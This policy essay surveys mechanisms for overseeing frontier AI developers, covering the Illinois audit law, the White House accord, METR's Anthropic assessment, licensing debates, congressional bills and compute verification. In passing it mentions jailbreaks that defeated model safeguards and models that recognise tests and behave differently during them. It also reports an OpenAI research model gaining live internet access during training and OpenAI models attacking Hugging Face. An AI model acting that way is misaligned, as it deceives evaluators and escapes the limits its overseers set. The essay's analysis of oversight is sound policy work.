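The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the section of the Act on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use and misleading statements. This duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, if that is later. The deadlines for reporting incidents are in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company met them, but must still check the part of the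 company's safety framework about identifying and responding to incidents.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring outside specialists. No official has to approve the choice of auditor. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's results.

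The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act mentions only "materials", not interviews or tests of the model, so a developer could dispute whether it must allow either. However, an auditor would struggle to assess internal controls, as the Act requires, without interviews.

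In its report, the auditor must:

- state whether the developer has substantially complied
- describe any material deviations, the reasons for them and how the company could improve
- assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- name the people who carried out the audit and disclose any conflicts of interest
- explain its methods and the kinds of information it reviewed

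The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, and for five years afterwards.

State officials may not see much more than the public does. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, because they exempted any in the state's possession from public records requests. The attorney general might get one during an investigation, but would need a reason to open one. A small amendment could give the state a right to read the full report, which would make the audits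 much more useful to it.

A more basic limit is that the auditor checks only whether the company complied with the Act and its own framework. If Developer A wrote a vague framework and followed it, the auditor would have to find that it had complied. The auditor could recommend improvements, but only to how the company ensures compliance. The first audits will probably be more useful for finding broken promises than for judging whether they were adequate.

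A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Skadden suggests that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. That would be sensible, since the duties to have a framework and to audit it start on the same day.

### The White House accord

The federal government has asked AI companies to hire auditors but has not required them to. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to build "robust internal controls", hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee consider the findings, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*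 (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text says it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

*'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor and Politico, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the one-page text. The text contained no penalties or timetable. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. The signatories were already taking or had already promised some of the measures, so it is hard to tell how much the accord changed.

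On 3 December the companies agreed dates with the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
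| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates are an improvement, because an outsider can check in January whether each company has named an auditor. But the companies have not agreed when the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The government and companies have yet to fully define the "key areas" that the accord's controls are supposed to monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The deadlines are also in an odd order, because each company must hire its auditor a month before it has to have any standards for the auditor to apply.

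None of the five commitments includes publishing the auditor's findings. A company could meet every deadline by hiring a friendly auditor, setting itself easy standards and showing the results only to its own directors. That may not happen, because a serious auditor would care about its reputation and directors would not want to ignore a written warning. But companies have a mixed record of keeping their earlier promises to the White House and at Seoul, which were more specific than this accord. The Associated Press quoted experts, including Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith.

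### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic had already given outsiders access by the time it signed. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at the company to study how much AI was speeding up its research, which could bring dangerous abilities sooner than its safety plans assumed. Their work amounted to about two and a half full-time posts, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

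METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the pace were as low as 1.3 times the earlier one or as high as 3 times.

The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index, designed by Epoch AI, that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tried other reasonable analyses and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

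METR also guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This is less certain than the speed itself, because staff numbers, computing power and research ideas were also changing.

The Associated Press's *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the doubling the same day. Some commentators went much further than METR. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away.

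Readers can check this only to a limited extent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic had the right to redact all non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

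A reader can therefore see roughly how much is missing, compare METR's different estimates and, with enough time, attempt a rough version of the benchmark analysis using published scores. But nobody outside the two organisations can examine the internal data or judge whether METR interpreted it well. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different figure.

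Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair. If AI research is speeding up, publishing the best methods would probably speed it up further. But the secrecy also protects the company from competitors and criticism, and the public can't tell how much each motive contributed. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without exposing anything more to rivals.

METR's access was most clearly useful in a smaller comparison. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate for the speedup factor of just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from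 the private data that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but said that those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, and someone who had read only that statement would have had no reason to question it. Like METR, an auditor in Illinois would see more than the public does, because the law gives it the unredacted version of whatever the company publishes.

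Anthropic invited METR in and has been more open to evaluators than most of its competitors. After reviewing an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR admitted that its methods would not stand up to a developer trying to game the process. Its 2026 work is probably between levels 1 and 2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. METR had deep access, but for a limited time, and most of its evidence came from the company.

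### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees speaking frankly, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about whether they can. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

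The three researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders do not have the evidence to decide who is right. If OpenAI is right, it enforced the kind of confidentiality rule that makes companies willing to give evaluators access at all. If the researchers are right, the company punished people for helping an evaluator do its work. In either case, OpenAI's engineers now have a reason to say less when an evaluator asks them a difficult question.

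Clear rules agreed in advance would help under both accounts. An audit agreement could name the employees who may speak to the auditor, list the subjects they may discuss and protect them from punishment for honest answers within those limits. Current law does not clearly provide this protection. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 do not cover conversations with a private evaluator such as METR.

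### Who pays the auditor, and who checks its work

People who support auditing AI developers often compare it to financial auditing. Investors cannot inspect a company's books themselves, so an outside firm does it for them and signs an opinion. The comparison is helpful, but financial audits had serious failures even after a century of practice.

The best-known case is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under that law, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, the auditor can't sell most kinds of consulting to the same client, and the partner in charge has to change every five years. A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board,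 inspects the auditors' work.

Illinois has adopted a small part of this. It bans financial interests and payment by results, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to rehire it. An auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed. The rule on financial interests may also be hard to apply. For example, Anthropic is working with Accenture as an evaluator, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, so it could pass a test of financial dependence, but it still benefits if customers trust Claude.

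METR took no fee, but that removes only part of the problem. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may not get access next time, and its work is valuable because of that access. Anthropic also decided what METR could publish.

There is good experimental evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid changes what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

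Regulators could copy most of this for AI. A state could charge large developers a fee, randomly assign auditors from an approved list and have a second team repeat part of each audit. Random assignment would be difficult at first because there may be only a few qualified organisations. It is also much harder to recheck whether a safety test was adequate than to remeasure pollution. But paying auditors centrally would require no scientific advances, and Illinois already plans to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its Act.

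Experts are scarce, though a rough calculation suggests that audits would need only a small number of them. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks for one question at one company. Illinois requires a safety framework to cover ten subjects. If each took as long as METR's question, an audit would need about 275 person-weeks, or six people working for a year. Auditing six companies would take fewer than 40 people. But auditors must be able to judge a training log or a pathogen experiment, and developers want to hire the same people and can pay them more. For now, the same few groups keep doing this work. METR, for instance, has also investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

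Standards will probably take longer to develop than a workforce. Financial auditors apply detailed accounting rules. The Illinois law requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no comparable rules exist for deciding whether a developer has tested a model enough. Until they do, two competent auditors could examine the same tests and disagree, and a company has an incentive to choose the more generous one. A financial auditor can also confirm an account balance with the company's bank, but an AI auditor cannot treat good behaviour in tests as proof of good behaviour in use, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

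Even with detailed standards, somebody has to inspect the auditors. In 2023 the American board that oversees financial auditors found significant deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the board picks many of them for inspection because they look risky. Without the inspections, though, companies and investors would have known little about these failures. Illinois has not given any official the job of repeating or grading AI audits. A bipartisan federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the private organisations that carry out AI audits.

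## Government testing and approval before release

An auditor's report may come out months after customers have started using a model. A government that wants to learn about dangers earlier can test the model before release, or require someone else to test it. It can do this in three ways. Under voluntary testing, a developer agrees to let officials test its model and can release it whatever they find. Under mandatory testing with a power to block, the law requires the developer to submit its model, and the developer can release it unless an official forbids this. Under licensing, releasing the model is illegal until an official approves it.

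Licensing and a power to block both let an agency stop a release, but they have opposite results when the agency is slow or unsure. Suppose testers have had Developer A's model for a month and still can't tell whether it would help a novice make a pathogen. An agency with a power to block needs grounds for using it, so without them the company can release the model. Under licensing, the company has to satisfy the agency first, so the model stays off the market.

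OpenAI has proposed something weaker than either. Its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, which Khan (2026) examines in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that examines frontier models. CAISI would have no power to stop a release, and if it had not finished testing by a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

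### Testing by agreement

Britain set up the first government body for testing frontier models in November 2023. Now called the AI Security Institute, it has no legal power to demand access to models, so it struggled at first to get it. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had still not given the institute access to models before release, although they had supported the idea at the Bletchley summit five months earlier.

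Access improved later that year. Anthropic let the British institute and its American counterpart, which became CAISI in 2025, test an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The testers routinely got past the model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are requests designed to make a model ignore its rules. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later. Other companies' models had similar weaknesses, so the result was not a strong reason to hold this one back. If the testers had found something worse, they could have asked Anthropic to wait but could not have required it to.

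Companies often have their own reasons to fix what testers find. In 2025 CAISI discovered two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a web browser for a customer. A skilled attacker could have combined them to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day. But the repair took little work, and the flaws threatened OpenAI's own customers. A finding that required six months of retraining would be a better test of whether voluntary arrangements work, and the public record contains no clear example of one.

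In December 2025 the British institute reported that it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. However, safeguards against biological misuse had become much harder to defeat. Testers needed about ten minutes to get past those of one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute probably contributed to this improvement by giving developers detailed reports on weaknesses in their systems, but the companies were also working on the problem.

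CAISI works through similar agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024, giving the American testers access to major new models before and after release. CAISI still has no basis in statute, so a Commerce Secretary could reorganise or close it without asking Congress. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

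Testers who have only a finished model also learn little about how the company made it. Under the proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, federal evaluators could ask for a company's internal figures on how much development work AI does without human review. The Act would also require CAISI's tests before release to measure whether a model can carry out AI research by itself. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a related plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. METR needed months inside Anthropic to study the same question, so a right to request figures would be an easy improvement, though officials would still depend on the company's own estimates.

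### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump extended voluntary testing on 2 June 2026 by signing the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark would be a set of secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers would find out whether their models met that threshold and, if so, give agencies access for up to 30 days before a wider release.

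The threshold is therefore a narrow capability threshold. Developer A's model could be excellent at designing pathogens and still not be covered if it was mediocre at finding software flaws. DLA Piper's *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order* (2026) suggests that similar arrangements could follow for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

Access before release also lets agencies and companies use a model that is good at finding flaws to search and repair their own systems before attackers have the same tool. The framework was to let the government help choose "trusted partners" for early access. A month might be enough to patch some important systems, but it would be a short time for a hospital or water company with old equipment and few engineers.

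The length of the window was controversial. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the order could harm American competitiveness. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the window shrank from 90 days in the original proposal to 30 in the final version. Lennett's (2026) *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* calls the shelved draft "nearly identical" to the signed order, so the shorter window may have been the main concession. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models.

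The 60 days ended on 1 August. The administration completed the framework that month but did not publish it, and smaller laboratories and advocacy groups criticised the secrecy. A large developer with staff in Washington and existing agreements can ask officials what they expect, but a small laboratory can't plan a release around rules it has not seen, and it may not know whether its model is likely to be covered. Advocates and journalists can't judge whether the testing is serious.

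One reasonable argument for keeping the benchmark secret is that, if the questions were public, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and foreign intelligence services could learn which kinds of attack worry the American government most. But this argument does not apply to the procedure. Without revealing any test questions, officials could publish who must be told about a new model, how long each step takes, which agencies may use the model and how a developer can challenge a designation.

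### How voluntary the testing is

Developers can legally refuse to take part, because the order creates no penalty and President Trump could not have created a licensing system for AI without a statute. But large American developers have strong reasons to take part. The government is a customer, controls exports, and since September has had a task force negotiating safety commitments with the heads of these companies. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules, which is sensible for those that expect to take part.

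Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring official approval for each release would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If they are right, the United States already has something close to licensing without a statute. However, they make the remark in passing and give no example of a release that officials stopped. The framework is unpublished and the benchmark is classified, so outsiders have little means of checking how often companies have delayed models because officials wanted them to.

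Testing is most likely hard to refuse for the few companies that deal with Washington every week, and truly optional for everyone else. The big companies face pressure without the protections that a law would give them, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. Developer B, the small company that plans to publish the weights of a capable distilled model, can ignore the arrangement.

### The case for licensing

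*Frontier AI regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, sets out what a licensing system would need. Governments would first have to develop safety standards and make sure they knew who was building frontier models. They could then enforce the standards by giving a supervisor powers to intervene, or by requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and perhaps also to train one. Under either approach, developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, use the results to decide how to deploy it, and keep watching for new dangers afterwards.

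Supporters of approval before release favour it because rules on use come too late. When a mistake can't be undone, it makes sense to require permission first. This argument is most persuasive for open weights. If Developer B had needed a licence to publish its model, officials could have examined the model while the company still held the only copy.

Drug regulation is the usual comparison. Under a 1938 American law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could block a new drug, but if it didn't object within 60 days of the application, the company could start selling. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. By late 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad.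 In 1962 Congress required the FDA's explicit approval before any new drug could be sold.

The United States largely escaped the disaster because one official stubbornly found a way around the deadline. A less confident reviewer might have let the 60 days pass. OpenAI's blueprint has the same weakness, since an understaffed CAISI that ran out of time could not delay a release, however worried its testers were.

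Aircraft are the other common comparison. A manufacturer has to show that a new design meets detailed standards before it can carry passengers, and flying has become extremely safe. But the value of approval depends on how well the regulator examines the design. The Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the work to Boeing's own employees. During development, Boeing had made an automatic flight-control system much more powerful, and key officials did not fully understand the change. The system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. A licensing agency that relied on Developer A's own test results could easily make the same mistake.

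### Objections to licensing

Delay is the most obvious drawback of requiring approval before release. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about four months after GPT-5, so a review of that length would often last until the model was obsolete. Suppose Developer A expects its new model to bring in an extra $50 million a month. A 30-day review would cost it about $50 million in sales. A ten-month review would cost it about $500 million, six times the cost of renting the chips to train the model at 2024 prices. People who would have used the model for medicine or software repair would also have to wait.

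A statutory time limit would reduce delay, but the testers might not finish. A month is long enough to attack a model's safeguards and run automated cyber tests, but a laboratory trial comparing novices with and without the model would probably take longer. The sensible compromise is to let the agency extend the limit only when early results are worrying, so that most models are still reviewed quickly.

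The capture objection is that large companies can afford lawyers and withstand a long wait for approval, while start-ups can't. Officials may also come to depend on the companies for expertise and for their next jobs. Critics had reason to be suspicious in 2023, when, as CSIS recalls, OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models. That suspicion is harder to sustain now. OpenAI's later blueprint gives testers no power to block a release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. If the leading companies thought licensing would protect them from competitors, they would presumably be asking for it.

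That does not remove the burden on small companies. A compute threshold high enough to spare most of them would also exempt Developer B. It would be fairer to give models a short, free test at a government laboratory and require a full application only for those that did badly.

The lack of clear safety standards is a more serious problem. A drug company knows before a trial what result would persuade the FDA, but no equivalent exists for frontier models, and testers can rarely prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. An agency without a standard would either approve whatever it could not prove dangerous, which would defeat the purpose of licensing, or refuse applications on instinct, which courts would probably not accept. Anderljung and colleagues are right to put the development of standards first. Until those standards exist, a rule that lets the agency block a release on specific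 evidence of danger is easier to defend than one that requires developers to prove their models safe.

Models also change after approval, and retraining, new tools or longer reasoning can add abilities that the testers never saw. Requiring a new licence for every change might lead a company to put off even safety repairs, but requiring none would let it get approval for a cautious version and then make it more capable. American medical regulators have a partial solution for devices that contain AI. The manufacturer describes future changes, and how it will test them, in its original application, and can then make those changes without applying again. This works for a device that reads X-rays because the maker knows what it wants to improve, but frontier developers often do not know what the next round of training will produce.

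Another solution is to license the company, as governments license banks, and inspect how it manages changes to all its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for regulating companies lends support to this approach. But a licence would not guarantee that every release was safe, just as a bank's licence doesn't guarantee that every loan is sound. Officials would still need to examine each open-weight model, because its release is permanent.

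### China's approval system for public services

China has run an approval system since August 2023. Its interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing for any service offered to the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A chatbot can't lawfully launch to the general public until the authorities have accepted its filing. The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. That office examines the service, and then the national office makes the final decision. Companies that build an app on a model already on file can usually use a simpler registration.

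The technical standard for these assessments is unusually precise. It lists 31 risks in five groups, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" and continuing with discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of individual rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The numbers in the 2024 version give a good idea of what officials check:

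- the company draws at least 4,000 samples from its training data, and people reading them must find at least 96% acceptable
- it keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a test must be acceptable
- the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer
- it must refuse no more than 5% of a set of ordinary questions, including some about politics, history and religion

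The last rule stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. The 31 risks do not include a model helping someone make a pathogen or break into a computer system, or a model escaping its developer's control. The system also does not cover research or internal use, and it may not cover a developer that only publishes weights and runs no service for the Chinese public. China's approval regime is the strictest of any major AI power, but these gaps make it one of the less relevant to the severe risks debated in other countries.

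China's approval system is still useful evidence about licensing. The authorities had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, and DeepSeek and Alibaba built some of the world's best open-weight models in the same period, so prior approval evidently need not stop an industry from advancing. However, content tests are fairly easy to standardise because an official can read an answer and decide whether it is acceptable, whereas a model's hidden abilities are much harder to find.

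Even precise numbers did not make the process predictable. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were asking companies' models questions in person, many about politically sensitive subjects. One company failed without understanding why, consulted its competitors, and passed on its second attempt, months after it had started. The political purpose makes the process even less predictable, since officials may not want to write down everything they would object to. An American or European agency testing for cyberattack or biological skills would have clearer aims, but if its benchmark were classified, companies would similarly have to guess how to pass.

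### Three bills in Congress

American legislators proposed prior approval well before the incidents of 2026. In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four other senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024), a bill to create that office within the Commerce Department. The following year Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an Energy Department programme to test advanced systems. Developers would have had to meet the programme's safety criteria before putting a system on the market, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Neither bill became law.

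*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing giving the federal government the power to block unsafe models and placing a legal duty of care on AI companies. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Three later proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing regime and let the government block dangerous models.

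| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Models covered | Frontier models; the July version used 10^26 FLOP | The most advanced models | Frontier models |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
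| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Official approval | Tests against standards set by the government |
| Power to block | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, with emergency orders to halt a model |

Independent verification organisations are officially recognised private bodies that test or audit developers. Under the July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the government would license them. Private testers can hire specialists at market salaries, which a government department usually can't. But if developers choose and pay them, they will have the same reasons to be lenient as other auditors. Government evaluators avoid that conflict, but Congress would have to find the money and staff for them.

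Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, is the only one of the three that amounts to full licensing. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for independent monitors inside AI companies and a law requiring every company to accept them. His bill offers the best protection against a slow or hesitant agency, because a model cannot be released until someone approves it. It is also the most vulnerable to missing standards.

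The revised FRONTIER Act demands the least. It would give officials the power to block a model but set no binding federal safety standard for models to meet, so Developer A's lawyers could dispute any decision to use that power. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that, under the original version, the Commerce Secretary alone would have appointed the Under Secretary responsible for the scheme, whereas the president nominates the department's other Under Secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The original version also did not mention CAISI. An official who can block the release of a product worth billions of dollars will come under great pressure, and may find it harder to resist if chosen by a single politician.

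Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, so it would cover the stage outsiders know least about. But they consider its most important provisions to be those on the pace of development, which no earlier bill had tried to regulate directly. CAISI could require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities, or the resources used to develop them, grow, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to prohibit fully automated AI research. Measuring the pace will be difficult, given how widely METR's estimates for a single company varied.

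A rule requiring approval before release would not have applied to the incident at OpenAI on 20 September, because the research model that gained access to the live internet was still in training. Even a test before internal deployment might have come too late. Of the proposals, the SAFE AI Act's emergency power is the most relevant. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a targeted authority to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". Officials would have had to know about the incident to use this power, and OpenAI announced its pause five days after the event. The power would therefore need good incident reporting, which the outline includes.

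Developer B remains a problem because it could publish the weights of its distilled model without anyone's approval. The model is far below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months later. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) gives 3 January 2027 as the start of Congress's next session. If Congress passed the bill that day, those measures would apply from July 2028. Some of the delay is justified, because CAISI would need to hire evaluators and write standards. Congress could shorten it by requiring developers to submit models for testing immediately, under the existing agreements, and adding the standards later.

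The three bills are very unlikely to become law by January. If they don't, they will lapse when this Congress ends, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican sponsor and the other two bills have none. President Trump, whose own order ruled out mandatory preclearance, could also veto any of them. California may act first. Its legislators opened their new session in early December with bills on self-improving AI and independent oversight of frontier developers.

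## Verifying chips, data centres and training runs

Officials can test or block a model only if they know about it, and most rules on frontier models start from a compute figure that the developer calculates itself. California's officials have no routine way to confirm that Developer A used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or that a rival claiming 9 × 10^25 stayed below the threshold. A government that signed a treaty limiting training runs would also have to trust its foreign competitors' figures. But a large run needs a great deal of equipment, which outsiders can check more easily than software.

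### How many chips a large run needs

Take a chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. It spends part of its time waiting for data, so assume that it achieves 40% of its peak speed. In 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, it performs

10^15 × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations

Developer A's run would therefore need

(1.2 × 10^26) / (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 39,000 chips

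This assumes that the chips are identical, never break down and do no other work, so a real cluster would probably be somewhat larger. If better engineering let the chips run at 50% of peak speed, about 31,000 would be enough.

A purchase of this size is hard to miss. At $30,000 each, a typical price for an H100 when it was new, the chips cost about $1.2 billion and fill nearly 5,000 servers. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the server and the cooling, so the cluster needs about 55 megawatts, as much as 45,000 American homes. An electricity company has to plan for that much demand. But 55 megawatts is only about 5% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, at New Carlisle, so the run could also take up a small part of a much bigger site.

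Newer chips and longer runs reduce the size of the cluster needed. The table uses the same 40% assumption for all four cases and assumes that each of the faster chips draws about 2.1 kilowatts.

| Chip speed (operations a second) | Length of run | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 90 days | 39,000 | 55 MW |
| 10^15 | 180 days | 19,000 | 27 MW |
| 2.5 × 10^15 | 90 days | 15,400 | 32 MW |
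| 2.5 × 10^15 | 365 days | 3,800 | 8 MW |

Few commercial developers would choose the last option, because a year is a long wait in such a fast-moving field, but a government might be more patient. Smaller runs are much harder to spot. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, takes about 3,200 of the older chips and 4.5 megawatts for 90 days, which is no more power than a large factory might use. Looking for big purchases and big buildings will therefore work for the largest runs but will tend to miss models that match the frontier of a year or two earlier.

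Purchases are also a poor guide if the developer rents its chips. At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler used, Developer A would pay about $84 million to rent them for its run, and the order for more than $1 billion of hardware would be in another company's accounts.

### Sales records and the Megaspeed case

A chip registry would work like a register of cars. The manufacturer would record each chip's identity number and its buyer, and every later owner would report moving, selling or scrapping it. Nearly all advanced chips come from a few factories, so the first entry would be reliable. Later entries would be harder to get right, because Nvidia sells mostly to server makers, which build the chips into computers and sell those to data-centre companies, sometimes through middlemen.

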